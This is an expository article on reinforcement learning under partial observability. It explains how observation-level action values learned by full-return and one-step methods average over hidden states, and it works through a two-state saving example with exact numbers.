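# What observation-level action values mean when one observation covers several hidden states

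## One observation, several hidden states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, improves its behavior by trial and error. At each time step, the learner receives some information about its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Many learners keep a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. Each entry, called an action value, estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action in that situation.

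The standard theory assumes that the learner sees the full state of the environment, but sensors often provide less. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) describe an agent that has to get from an office to a printer and tends to end up in one of two places that both look like "hall". The two places call for different actions, but the agent stores what it learns in both under the same set of entries for "hall". This situation, in which two or more hidden states give the same observation, is called aliasing.

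Under aliasing, two learners in the same environment can settle on different values for the same observation and action, even if neither program has a bug. This can happen when the learners follow the same policy but turn rewards into estimates differently. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) examines a family of estimators that ranges from looking one step ahead to averaging complete outcomes. All of them give the same values when the observations carry all the relevant information, but the values may differ under aliasing. The values can also differ when learners run the same algorithm on data from different policies, because the values they settle on then depend on the policy that gathered the data. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) shows this for one version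 of the algorithm.

### States, returns and values

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, an expected reward R(s,a) for taking a in s, and a probability P(s′|s,a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect the expected reward or the next-state probabilities. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s.

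Most learners aim at the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, the next reward counts in full, the one after it half, and the one after that a quarter, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Kaelbling and colleagues say γ can be read as an interest rate, the chance of surviving another step, or a device that keeps the sum finite. For tasks without an end, the main alternative is the average reward, which is the long-run reward per time step. It needs no discount factor, and rewards received only at the beginning don't affect it.

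The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return for a learner that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking a in s first and following π afterwards. Two equations tie them together:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), summing over next states s′

V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a), summing over actions a

An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to. Every finite MDP has a deterministic policy that maximizes the value of all states at once. A learner that has the optimal action values can follow such a policy by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

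In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment works as before, but the learner receives an observation o instead of the state s. Each hidden state produces each observation with a fixed probability that does not depend on the policy. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) point out in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that hiding a state does not change its value. If the environment enters s, the expected return from there is still V^π(s). The environment and the policy therefore determine the state-level value Q^π(s,a), whether or not any learner can measure it.

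Hiding the state does change how well a policy can do. The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions, as *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) explains, or equivalently on the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given that history. Computing beliefs requires a model of the environment, which a reinforcement learner usually lacks. Even with a model, finding the best policy for a finite-horizon problem takes computation that grows exponentially with the length of the horizon, according to *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Many learners therefore settle for a memoryless policy, which picks actions, possibly at random, from the current observation alone. More generally, a learner may use any summary of the past, called an agent state, in place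 of the hidden state. The current observation is the simplest agent state.

A memoryless learner can do much worse than one that sees the state. Singh and colleagues give an environment with two states, one observation and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves to the other state, while the other action gives −R and stays put. The rewarded action differs between the two states. A learner that sees the state collects R every time. A memoryless learner that always picks the same action collects R at most once and −R forever after, a loss of 2γR/(1 − γ) compared with the learner that sees the state, and this loss grows without limit as R increases. Choosing actions by flipping a fair coin does better, with an average reward of 0. Randomness also helps in the printer example, where any memoryless rule without it takes infinitely many steps on average. The best random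 rule goes east in the hall with probability about 0.6 and west with probability about 0.4.

### Four update rules

A learner has no access to R and P, so it must estimate values from experience. Each of the four rules below moves a stored estimate towards a target, and the step size α sets how far. The rules are written for a visible state s, but a learner under aliasing uses them with o in place of s.

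Monte Carlo waits for the complete return G that followed a visit to s and moves the stored value towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The same method works for state–action pairs. The result is a full-return estimate, in effect an average of the observed returns. In a task that never ends, one has to cut the return off somewhere, but this introduces little error when γ is small. At γ = 0.5 and with rewards of at most 3, the rewards after the twentieth contribute less than 0.00001 in total.

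TD(0), short for temporal-difference learning with a one-step lookahead, does not wait. It uses the next reward r and the value already stored for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This is a one-step estimate, and building one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. SARSA applies bootstrapping to action values. It is named after the quantities used in each update: state, action, reward, next state, and next action.

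Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here a′ is the action that the learner really takes in s′. Q-learning replaces it with the best-looking action there, whether or not the learner takes it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)], with the maximum over a′

A small data set from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), shows how waiting for the full return differs from bootstrapping. It has eight episodes, without discounting. One starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends there with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. The obvious estimate for the value of B is 6/8 = 0.75. For A, Monte Carlo gives 0, because the only return observed from A was 0. TD(0), run over the data until it converges, gives 0.75, because A led to B and B is worth 0.75. Sutton and Barto prefer the second estimate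 if the process is Markov, since then it does not matter how one got to B. With unlimited data from an MDP, the two methods agree. But if B is an observation that covers two hidden states, and A always leads to the one that gives no reward, the correct value for A is 0 and the two methods still disagree however much data there is.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

An on-policy learner evaluates or improves the same policy that picks its actions. An off-policy learner evaluates or improves a target policy π using data gathered by a behavior policy μ. SARSA is on-policy because its update target uses the action the learner took. Q-learning is off-policy because its update target assumes the best action from the next state onwards, while the data may come from a policy that often acts differently.

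On-policy and off-policy learners can learn different action values even when no state is hidden. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, each step gives a reward of −1 and stepping off the cliff gives −100, and both learners explore by picking a random action a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge. SARSA learns a longer route farther from the edge, because its values account for its own random actions, which can lead off the cliff. This disagreement is harmless because each number is the value of a definite way of acting, and anyone who knows which rule produced it knows what it means.

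Under full observation, Q-learning also converges to the same values whichever policy gathered the data. This convenience made it popular, and Kaelbling and colleagues call the algorithm "exploration insensitive". Aliasing breaks the argument for this property at an identifiable point.

Take a single cell of the table, for state s and action a, and consider all the updates it ever receives. The rewards in those updates average R(s,a). The next states occur with probabilities P(s′|s,a). By the Markov property neither depends on how the learner got to s or on which policy happened to choose a there. The remaining part of the target, the maximum over a′, makes no reference to what the learner does next. So the updates pull the cell, on average, towards

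R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

and they do so for data from a cautious policy, a reckless one or a coin. The behavior policy affects only how often each cell gets an update. Only one table satisfies all these equations at once, because each expected update shrinks the largest error in the table by at least the factor γ. This contraction also drives the proofs in Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. The remaining conditions are mild, and the course notes *Q-Learning* spell them out: the behavior policy must keep visiting every state–action pair, and the step sizes must shrink, but not so fast that learning stops early (their sum is infinite, the sum of their squares finite).

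When an observation replaces the state s, the average reward for going east in "hall" is no longer a fixed property of the environment. It depends on how often the agent was in each hall when it went east, and so on how the agent behaves. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) describes the common practice as running the Q-learning update as if the agent state had the Markov property, although it does not. The problem may not be visible in the resulting table, because the values can still converge. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that Q-learning on observations oscillates in some simple environments, but *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) reports convergence for a fixed behavior policy under conditions much like the usual ones.

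### The saving example

An environment with two hidden states, rich and poor, and two actions, save and spend, is enough to show all this with exact numbers. From either state, saving leads to rich and spending leads to poor. In rich, saving gives a reward of 2 and spending gives 3. In poor, saving gives 1 and spending gives 0. The learner gets the same observation in both states, so a memoryless policy is defined by one number, the probability p of saving. The discount factor is 0.5.

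A learner with any memory could infer the hidden state from its last action, or from each reward once it arrives, since all four rewards differ. A table indexed by the current observation uses neither to tell the states apart.

For p = 0.8 the values of the two states satisfy

V(rich) = 0.8 × [2 + 0.5 V(rich)] + 0.2 × [3 + 0.5 V(poor)]

V(poor) = 0.8 × [1 + 0.5 V(rich)] + 0.2 × [0 + 0.5 V(poor)]

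Multiplying out gives V(rich) = 2.2 + 0.4 V(rich) + 0.1 V(poor) and V(poor) = 0.8 + 0.4 V(rich) + 0.1 V(poor). The right-hand sides differ only in the constant, so V(rich) is higher by 1.4. Substituting V(poor) = V(rich) − 1.4 into the equation for rich gives V(rich) = 2.06 + 0.5 V(rich), so V(rich) = 4.12 and V(poor) = 2.72. An action value is the reward plus half the value of the state the action leads to. That half is 2.06 after saving and 1.36 after spending.

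| Hidden state | Action | Reward | Next state | State-level value at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rich | save | 2 | rich | 2 + 2.06 = 4.06 |
| rich | spend | 3 | poor | 3 + 1.36 = 4.36 |
| poor | save | 1 | rich | 1 + 2.06 = 3.06 |
| poor | spend | 0 | poor | 0 + 1.36 = 1.36 |

The better action depends on the state. In rich, spending beats saving by 0.30; in poor, saving beats spending by 1.70. A Q-learner that could see the state would learn this and converge to the optimal values, which are those of the policy that spends when rich and saves when poor. In rich, these values are 4.33 for saving and 4.67 for spending. In poor, they are 3.33 for saving and 1.67 for spending. The Q-learner would converge to the same values from data gathered at any p strictly between 0 and 1, including 0.8 and 0.2.

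The average reward is easier to get. The last action fixes the current state, and that action was saving with probability p, so in the long run the environment is in rich for a share p of the time. There the policy earns 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p per step on average. In poor, for the remaining share 1 − p, it earns p. Together that makes

p(3 − p) + (1 − p)p = 4p − 2p²

Always saving yields 2 per step, always spending yields 0, and p = 0.8 yields 1.92. The formula increases up to p = 1, so by this measure a memoryless learner should always save. A learner that sees the state cannot earn more than 2 per step either. If it spends when rich and saves when poor, its rewards alternate between 3 and 1, which average 2. It does better only in discounted return, which starting from rich is 4.67, compared with 4 for always saving.

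The memoryless learner's table has two cells, one for saving and one for spending. A learner that mostly saves is usually rich when it spends, so it mostly records a reward of 3 for spending, while one that mostly spends is usually poor when it does so and mostly records 0. At p = 0.8, saving has two values in the environment, 4.06 and 3.06, and spending has two, 4.36 and 1.36. The learner has only one cell for each action, so what number does it store there?

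## Working out the weights on the hidden states

Each cell in the saving example's table mixes visits in the rich state with visits in the poor state, so interpreting the stored value requires knowing the proportions. These proportions are called occupancy weights. For a stated policy, w(s|o) is the share of visits to observation o at which the hidden state is s. The learner cannot compute the weights because it never sees s, but they can be computed by someone who has a model of the environment and knows how the data were generated.

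### The calculation

Suppose a fixed memoryless policy μ gathers the data. Each step has a hidden state, an observation and an action, and these triples form a Markov chain. The probability of going from (s,o,a) to (s′,o′,a′) is

P(s′|s,a) × P(o′|s′) × μ(a′|o′)

The next task is to find the chain's limiting distribution d(s,o,a), which is the probability of each triple once the chain has run long enough to forget where it started. It solves a set of linear equations: the probability of each triple equals the total probability flowing into it, and all the probabilities add up to 1. Then take the triples that contain the observation of interest, add them up over actions, and divide:

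w(s|o) = d(s,o) / Σ d(s′,o), summing over hidden states s′

When the learner has some memory, Sinha and colleagues add the agent state to the chain and condition on that state instead of on the observation.

A memoryless policy allows a shortcut. It is enough to solve for the long-run share d(s) of each hidden state and then apply Bayes' rule, as Singh and colleagues do:

w(s|o) = P(o|s) d(s) / Σ P(o|s′) d(s′)

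The environment fixes P(o|s), so the policy affects the weights only through d(s). Singh and colleagues assume the hidden process is ergodic under every stationary policy. This means every state can be reached from every other and the process does not cycle with a fixed period, so d(s) exists and does not depend on the starting state.

In the saving example, we found earlier that the long-run share is d(rich) = p, which solves the equation for rich, d(rich) = p × d(rich) + p × d(poor). There is only one observation, so w(rich) = p as well. At p = 0.8, the learner saves in rich on 64% of steps, spends in rich on 16%, saves in poor on 16% and spends in poor on 4%. At p = 1, the ergodicity assumption strictly fails because a learner that always saves never returns to poor. The limit still exists, with all the weight on rich, but the cell for spending gets no data.

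When there are several observations, Bayes' rule also takes into account how likely each one is in each hidden state. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 in rich and 0.3 in poor. If the learner ignores the lamp and saves with probability 0.8, the state is rich and the lamp is lit on 72% of steps, and the state is poor and the lamp is lit on 6%. This gives w(rich|lit) = 0.72/0.78 = 0.92, and the same calculation gives w(rich|dark) = 0.36. If the learner instead saves with probability 0.2 when the lamp is lit and 0.8 when it is dark, it saves with probability 0.26 in rich and 0.62 in poor, which lowers d(rich) to 0.46. The lamp is as reliable as before, but the weights on rich fall to 0.72 when it is lit and 0.11 when it is dark.

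### Long-run, discounted and per-episode weights

A hidden state's share of visits depends on which visits one counts. A learner that updates at every step of one long run weights all steps equally, so the long-run weights above apply. This holds even if the learner discounts rewards, because discounting changes the return computed from each visit but not how often the learner visits each state.

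Discounted weights belong to a different question, namely how much return a policy collects from a given start. They discount visits in the same way as the return discounts rewards:

d_γ(s) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s at step 0) + γ Pr(s at step 1) + γ² Pr(s at step 2) + …]

In the saving example, the environment is in rich with some start probability at step 0 and with probability p at every later step. At γ = 0.5, the discounted weight on rich is 0.5 times the start probability plus 0.5p. Starting from rich with p = 0.8, the weight is 0.9. The policy earns 2.2 per step in rich and 0.8 in poor, so the weighted average reward is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.06. Dividing by 1 − γ gives V(rich) = 4.12.

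Some algorithms are designed to sample visits in these proportions. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) describe how to do this in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. The algorithm draws a random stopping time from a geometric distribution with success rate 1 − γ, runs the policy until then, and uses the state reached. At γ = 0.5, this is equivalent to tossing a coin at each step and stopping on heads.

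For tasks that end, the natural count is the expected number of visits per episode. The weight on a hidden state is its expected visits times P(o|s), divided by the total of these products for o. Suppose the saving example runs in episodes of three steps that start in poor. At p = 0.8, an episode has 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 expected visits to rich, out of 3, so the weight on rich is 0.53.

| Way of counting, at p = 0.8 | Weight on rich, starting in rich | Weight on rich, starting in poor |
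|---|---|---|
| Long run | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Per three-step episode | 0.87 | 0.53 |

When episodes differ in length, one has to pool the visits before dividing. If half the episodes last one step, spent in poor, and the other half last nine steps, all spent in rich, then 90% of visits are to rich. Averaging the shares episode by episode would give 50%, which is wrong for a learner that updates at every visit. (Episodes in which the same observation comes up repeatedly raise further problems, which the absent-minded driver illustrates later.)

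The same calculation can produce all of these weights. For per-episode weights, the chain restarts from the start distribution whenever an episode ends. For discounted weights, it restarts with probability 1 − γ after every step. The weights are then the long-run shares of steps that the restarting chain spends in each hidden state.

### When there is no limiting distribution

The convergence proofs for learners under aliasing rely on a limiting distribution. This distribution may not exist or may not be unique, for several reasons, some of which are easier to deal with than others.

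Cycling is the mildest problem. If the data-gatherer saves with probability 0.2 on even steps and 0.8 on odd steps, the environment is in rich with probability 0.8 on even steps and 0.2 on odd steps, because the hidden state reflects the previous action. These probabilities never converge. The environment still spends half its time in rich over the long run, but that average hides the alternation. Sinha and colleagues use a separate limiting distribution for each phase of the cycle, and their periodic learner keeps a separate table for each phase.

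If an agent can get stuck in different places, the weights depend on where it starts as well as on its policy. Lambrechts and colleagues give an example with two doors, one to a room with treasure and one to a room with a tiger. The doors have labels, but both rooms are dark inside, and an agent that enters one stays there forever. If an agent always enters and starts equally often in each of the four positions (the two rooms and the spots outside them), half of all visits to "dark" are in the treasure room. If it always starts outside the treasure room instead, all of them are. One therefore has to state both the start distribution and the policy. The figure of one half also comes from pooling many runs. A learner that trains on a single run has a weight of either 0 or 1 on the treasure room, depending on which room it ended up in.

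A policy that keeps changing has no fixed weights, which is why Singh and colleagues restrict their Q-learning result to a policy that stays fixed during learning.

### Weights are not beliefs

Occupancy weights, like beliefs, assign probabilities to the hidden states, but they use only the current observation, while a belief uses the full history of observations and actions.

Once the history is given, the belief does not depend on the policy that produced it. To see why, write down the probability of one particular path of hidden states together with the observed history:

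P(s₀) P(o₀|s₀) μ(a₀|h₀) P(s₁|s₀,a₀) P(o₁|s₁) μ(a₁|h₁) …

Here hₜ is the history up to step t. If the policy chooses actions from the history alone, its factors μ(a₀|h₀), μ(a₁|h₁), … are the same for every path of hidden states, so they cancel when we divide by the total to get the belief. The policy affects only how often each history occurs.

The weight w(s|o) is the average belief in s over all histories that end in o, with each history counted as often as the policy produces it. In the saving example, a history whose last action is saving gives a belief of 1 that the state is rich, and one whose last action is spending gives a belief of 0. Saving is the last action in a share p of histories, so the weight on rich is p.

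An example with noisy observations in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) shows the difference. The environment is in a good or a bad state, each with probability 1/2, and never leaves it. The good state always gives the observation "good", while the bad state gives "good" or "bad" with equal probability. The belief in the good state is 2/3 after one "good" and 4/5 after two in a row, and a single "bad" brings it to 0 for the rest of the run. Given only the current observation "good", the weight on the good state is 2/3 at every step. At the second step, it is the average of the beliefs after "good, good" (4/5) and "bad, good" (0), weighted 5 to 1 because the first history is five times as common.

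How much a learner loses by keeping only the observation depends on the gap between the beliefs and the weights. Lambrechts and colleagues measure this gap by total variation, which for two hidden states is the absolute difference between the probabilities that the belief and the weights assign to either state. Their bound on the error of a learner that bootstraps on agent states includes a discounted sum of this gap over future steps. In the saving example at p = 0.8, the gap is 0.2 after saving and 0.8 after spending, or 0.32 on average. The average gap is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero at p = 1, where the learner's behavior makes the hidden state certain.

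### Do the hidden states have fixed values?

The weights are useful only if the state-level values they average are well defined. For a memoryless policy, the value Q^π(s,a) is well defined because the hidden state determines the probabilities of everything that follows. Baisero and Amato prove that it generally isn't well defined for policies that use the full history.

In the Heaven-Hell test environment, an agent comes to a fork where one branch leads to heaven and the other to hell, and a priest elsewhere can reveal which is which. The hidden state consists of the agent's position and the location of heaven. An agent at the fork has better prospects if it has visited the priest, but the hidden state is the same either way, so being at the fork with heaven on the left has no single value.

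Averaging over the histories that could have led to the state does not work, because it requires the probability of each history given the state, over histories of every length, and no such distribution exists. A history gets longer at every step, so it cannot have a limiting distribution, even if the hidden state has one. Baisero and Amato point out that values with a time index, V_t^π(s), are well defined, since all histories at step t have the same length.

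The trouble also showed up in their experiments, where they trained history-based agents on eight navigation tasks with a learning signal computed from estimated values of the hidden states. These agents did about as well as the alternatives on one task. On the other seven, they failed, settled on inferior behavior or became unstable. A finite memory avoids the problem of definition because, as Lambrechts and colleagues note, the hidden state and the agent state together form a Markov process, so each pair has a fixed value.

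Even for a memoryless policy, averaging the values of the hidden states can give the wrong expected return if one state can produce several observations. Suppose the agent in the good-or-bad example earns 1 whenever it chooses the action "good", and always chooses the action that matches its latest observation. At γ = 0.5, the good state has a value of 2 and the bad state a value of 1. After a first observation of "good", averaging these with weights 2/3 and 1/3 gives 1.67, but the true expected return is 1.83. The average is too low because the bad state's value includes occasions when the agent sees "bad" and earns nothing, whereas an agent that has just seen "good" is certain to earn 1 on that step.

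Averaging action values fixes this. The action "good" is worth 2 in the good state and 1.5 in the bad one, and the weighted average is 1.83. So the weights should be applied to Q^π(s,a), with the action held fixed, not to V^π(s). In the saving example, both states always give the same observation, so either average works.

### Weights that depend on the action

A table has a separate cell for each action, so strictly speaking the relevant weights are w(s|o,a), the share of hidden state s among visits to o at which the data-gatherer took action a. If one fixed memoryless policy gathers the data, the action makes no difference:

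d(s,o,a) = d(s,o) μ(a|o)

w(s|o,a) = d(s,o) μ(a|o) / Σ d(s′,o) μ(a|o) = d(s,o) / Σ d(s′,o) = w(s|o)

The proof needs μ(a|o) to be the same in every hidden state and throughout the data. Real data often violate one of these conditions.

**Data-gatherers who see more than the learner.** Suppose the data come from someone who can tell rich from poor, and who spends when rich and saves when poor, each with probability 0.9. The long-run share of rich solves d = 0.1d + 0.9(1 − d), so it is 0.5. But 90% of spending happens in rich and 90% of saving in poor, so w(rich|spend) = 0.9 and w(rich|save) = 0.1. The recorded reward for spending averages 2.7, whereas spending at random moments in the same data would have averaged 1.5. A data-gatherer with the same sensor as the learner can also tell the states apart by remembering the last action.

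Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) gives the example of a physician who prescribes an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients. Wealthier patients tend to do better whatever they take, so a learner that does not see wealth will overrate the drug.

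More data won't correct an estimator that treats the observation as the state. In *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021) simulated an environment with two states, two observations and two actions, in which the data-gatherer picked the action matching the hidden state with probability 0.75. The true value of choosing actions at random was 4.94, but a standard estimator of this kind gave 7.0, even with 10,000 runs of 100 steps each. When the match probability was 0.25, the estimate was 3.0 and the true value 5.03. The estimator was right only when the match probability was 0.5, which made the action independent of the state. Shi and colleagues also stress that the data alone cannot show whether such confounding is present, so one has to know how the data-gatherer chose actions.

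Tennenholtz and colleagues show that one can sometimes correct the bias from an informed data-gatherer by using past and present observations as two separate clues to the hidden state. Suppose that in a single step of the saving example, with rich and poor equally likely and the same informed data-gatherer, the records contain two noisy readings of the hidden state. Each is correct with probability 0.8, and the data-gatherer used neither. Among spending visits where the first reading is "rich", the average reward is 2.92 and the second reading is "rich" 78.4% of the time. Where the first reading is "poor", the average reward is 2.08 and the second reading is "rich" 61.5% of the time. The average reward and the frequency of a "rich" second reading both rise linearly with the share of visits that are really in rich, so the two groups determine the line reward = 5 × frequency − 1. Over all visits,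 whatever the action, the second reading is "rich" half the time. The line then gives a reward of 1.5, the correct average for spending at random moments.

This works only if the first reading helps predict the second. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore require at least as many distinct observations as hidden states, and certain matrices of observation probabilities must be invertible. Their method fails if the hidden state is drawn afresh at each step, because past observations then carry no information about it. Estimating the inverses can also require very large samples. The saving example doesn't meet these requirements because it has only one observation. Shi and colleagues extend the approach to continuous observations, and in their simulation the corrected estimates were 5.01 and 5.07 in the two confounded cases.

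More recent papers study several versions of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) uses a setting close to the one here. The data-gatherer chooses actions using both the hidden and the observed state, and the correction again relies on such clues, known as proxy variables. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies data from a demonstrator when hidden factors link the action, the reward and the next state. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) considers single decisions made by an agent who had unrecorded information.

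*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model in which the learner sees the state but not an additional factor, whose distribution depends only on that state. The environment alone therefore fixes the weights on the missing factor given the state, and the data-gatherer can distort them only through the choice of action. The survey concludes that policy evaluation must use the probabilities of outcomes when one sets the action, rather than the probabilities of outcomes when the data-gatherer chose it. In the saving example, the hidden state results from earlier actions, so changing the policy shifts the weights even without confounding.

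**Pooled data.** Many learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they draw their updates. The buffer usually contains data from many versions of the policy. Suppose half of it comes from a long run at p = 0.2 and half from a long run at p = 0.8. Each policy is memoryless, so within each run the weights do not depend on the action. But most of the saving in the buffer comes from the second run, in which the environment was mostly in rich. Together, the two runs give

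w(rich|save) = (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.68

w(rich|spend) = (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32

No single memoryless policy could produce these weights, since it would give both actions the same one.

The weights also depend on the order in which the policies take turns. If the data-gatherer switches between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 at every step, as in the cycling example, the buffer again contains equal parts of both. But the policy that saves often now always acts just after the one that spends often, when the environment is usually in the poor state, so the weights swap to 0.32 for saving and 0.68 for spending. If the data-gatherer instead picks one of the two policies by a coin toss before each step, this is the same as saving with probability 0.5, so both weights are 0.5.

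## Reading a table learned on-policy

Suppose two learners in the saving example follow the same fixed policy, which saves with probability 0.8. They see the same stream of actions and rewards, and both estimate how good each action is under that policy. One averages full returns and gets 3.86 for saving and 3.76 for spending. The other uses SARSA and gets 3.72 for saving and 4.32 for spending. More data will not remove the difference, because the two tables have converged to different quantities.

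### Full returns average the state-level values

A full-return learner fills the cell for o and a with the average of all the returns that followed when it took a at o. To find what this average converges to, sort the visits by hidden state. The state is s in a share w(s|o,a) of them. The returns after those visits average Q^π(s,a), because the observation has no further influence once the state and the action are given. With a fixed memoryless policy the weights do not depend on the action, so the cell converges to

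Q(o,a) = Σ w(s|o) Q^π(s,a), summing over hidden states s

In the saving example at p = 0.8, the weight on rich is 0.8, which gives

save: 0.8 × 4.06 + 0.2 × 3.06 = 3.86

spend: 0.8 × 4.36 + 0.2 × 1.36 = 3.76

So 3.86 is the expected return if someone stops the learner at a random moment, makes it save once, and then lets it carry on as before. It isn't the value of saving in either state. The two cells are nearly tied because the differences within the two states almost cancel when weighted by time. Spending is better by 0.30 in rich, where the learner is 80% of the time, and saving is better by 1.70 in poor, where it is the other 20%.

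The derivation never assumes that observations have the Markov property. Singh and colleagues make the same point about values in general and define the value of an observation as the weighted average of V^π(s) over its hidden states. The good-or-bad example showed why it is safer to average action values. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines observation-level action values as this kind of average and notes that full-return estimates converge to them, though with high variance.

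The noise matters when the values in two cells are close. In the saving example, the returns that follow spending have a standard deviation of 1.25, mostly because the learner is sometimes rich and sometimes poor when it spends. The two cells differ by only 0.10, so the learner has to spend several hundred times before the ranking is reasonably certain.

Full returns also work with average reward instead of discounting. In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan subtract the average reward from each reward before adding up what followed a visit. The sums would become too noisy without discounting, so their algorithm uses a discount factor that slowly approaches 1 as visits accumulate. The resulting values measure how much more or less reward than average follows an action. In the saving example, they are 0.16 for saving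 and −0.64 for spending, so saving still has the higher value.

### One-step learning solves an averaged environment

SARSA bootstraps on the stored value of the next observation and action, and that value is itself an average over hidden states. A result about TD(0), which stores one value per observation, explains how this affects the table.

Singh and colleagues prove that TD(0), run on observations under a fixed memoryless policy, converges with probability one to the solution of

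V(o) = Σ π(a|o) Σ w(s|o) [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(o′|s,a) V(o′)]

where the sums run over actions a, hidden states s and next observations o′, and P(o′|s,a) is the probability that o′ comes next after taking a in s. The theorem requires the hidden process to be ergodic and the step sizes to meet the usual conditions for TD(0). The step sizes must also never increase.

The proof first considers a learner that accumulates its changes over many steps and then applies them together. Over a long enough batch, the fraction of visits to o in which the hidden state is s is close to w(s|o), so the combined change moves the table towards the right-hand side of the equation. The remaining error shrinks as the batches get longer. Singh and colleagues then use an earlier convergence result to show that updating at every step leads to the same limit.

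The theorem extends to SARSA as long as the policy stays fixed. SARSA is then TD(0) with the pair (o,a) in the role of the observation and the triple (s,o,a) in the role of the hidden state. The triples form a Markov chain, as the previous section explained, so the theorem applies if this chain is ergodic. The table converges to the solution of

Q(o,a) = R̄(o,a) + γ Σ P̄(o′|o,a) Σ π(a′|o′) Q(o′,a′)

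with averaged rewards and averaged transitions:

R̄(o,a) = Σ w(s|o) R(s,a)

P̄(o′|o,a) = Σ w(s|o) P(o′|s,a)

This is the ordinary equation for action values with observations in place of states. It describes a fully observed decision process, which *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* calls the effective MDP. It can be pictured as an environment that redraws the hidden state at every step, using the weights for the current observation. In that environment, the past would carry no information beyond the current observation, and SARSA's values would be correct.

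The same paper illustrates the difference with a T-shaped maze. The color of the first square, blue or red, indicates which way to turn at the junction, but at the junction the agent sees only that it has arrived there. In the real maze, going up after a blue start always reaches the goal, but in the effective MDP it does so half the time, because the model mixes blue-start and red-start episodes.

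The effective MDP depends on the policy, through the weights, and on how the learner samples its visits. The paper on the lambda discrepancy builds this MDP with discounted weights, while Singh and colleagues use long-run weights, which are right for the saving example.

With redrawing, the learner in the saving example would be rich with probability 0.8 at every step, whatever it had just done. The averaged rewards are

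save: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8

spend: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4

Under the policy, the reward averages 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 1.92 per step. Both actions lead back to the only observation, so its value satisfies V = 1.92 + 0.5V, which gives V = 3.84. The discounted future value is 0.5 × 3.84 = 1.92, so the table converges to 1.8 + 1.92 = 3.72 for saving and 2.4 + 1.92 = 4.32 for spending.

Anyone with a model of the environment can compute both tables using the same two operations in a different order. For the full-return table, they solve for the values of the hidden states, then average them. For the one-step table, they average the rewards and transitions, then solve for the values.

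The one-step equation has only one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction, as in Q-learning under full observation. Suppose two tables both solve it, and let D be their largest difference in any cell. If we put each table into the right-hand side and subtract, the rewards cancel and the results differ by at most γD. The right-hand side returns each solution unchanged, so D ≤ γD, and since γ < 1, D must be 0. In the saving example, applying the equation repeatedly from V = 0 gives 1.92, 2.88, 3.36 and so on, halving the distance to 3.84 each time.

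### Why the ranking reverses

Both learners agree on the average immediate reward for each action. The disagreement comes entirely from what they add for the future.

| Action | Average reward | Future part, full returns | Future part, one-step | Full-return value | One-step value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| save | 1.80 | 2.06 | 1.92 | 3.86 | 3.72 |
| spend | 2.40 | 1.36 | 1.92 | 3.76 | 4.32 |

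Saving always leads to the rich state, which is worth 4.12, and spending always leads to the poor state, which is worth 2.72. Full returns reflect this difference because they include the rewards that followed. The one-step target uses the stored value of the next observation, and that observation is the same after either action. One-step learning therefore values saving 0.14 below its true average and spending 0.56 above its true average.

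The low rewards that follow spending go into the SARSA table's cell for whichever action comes next. There they mix with rewards earned after saving, and no update carries the difference back to the action that caused it.

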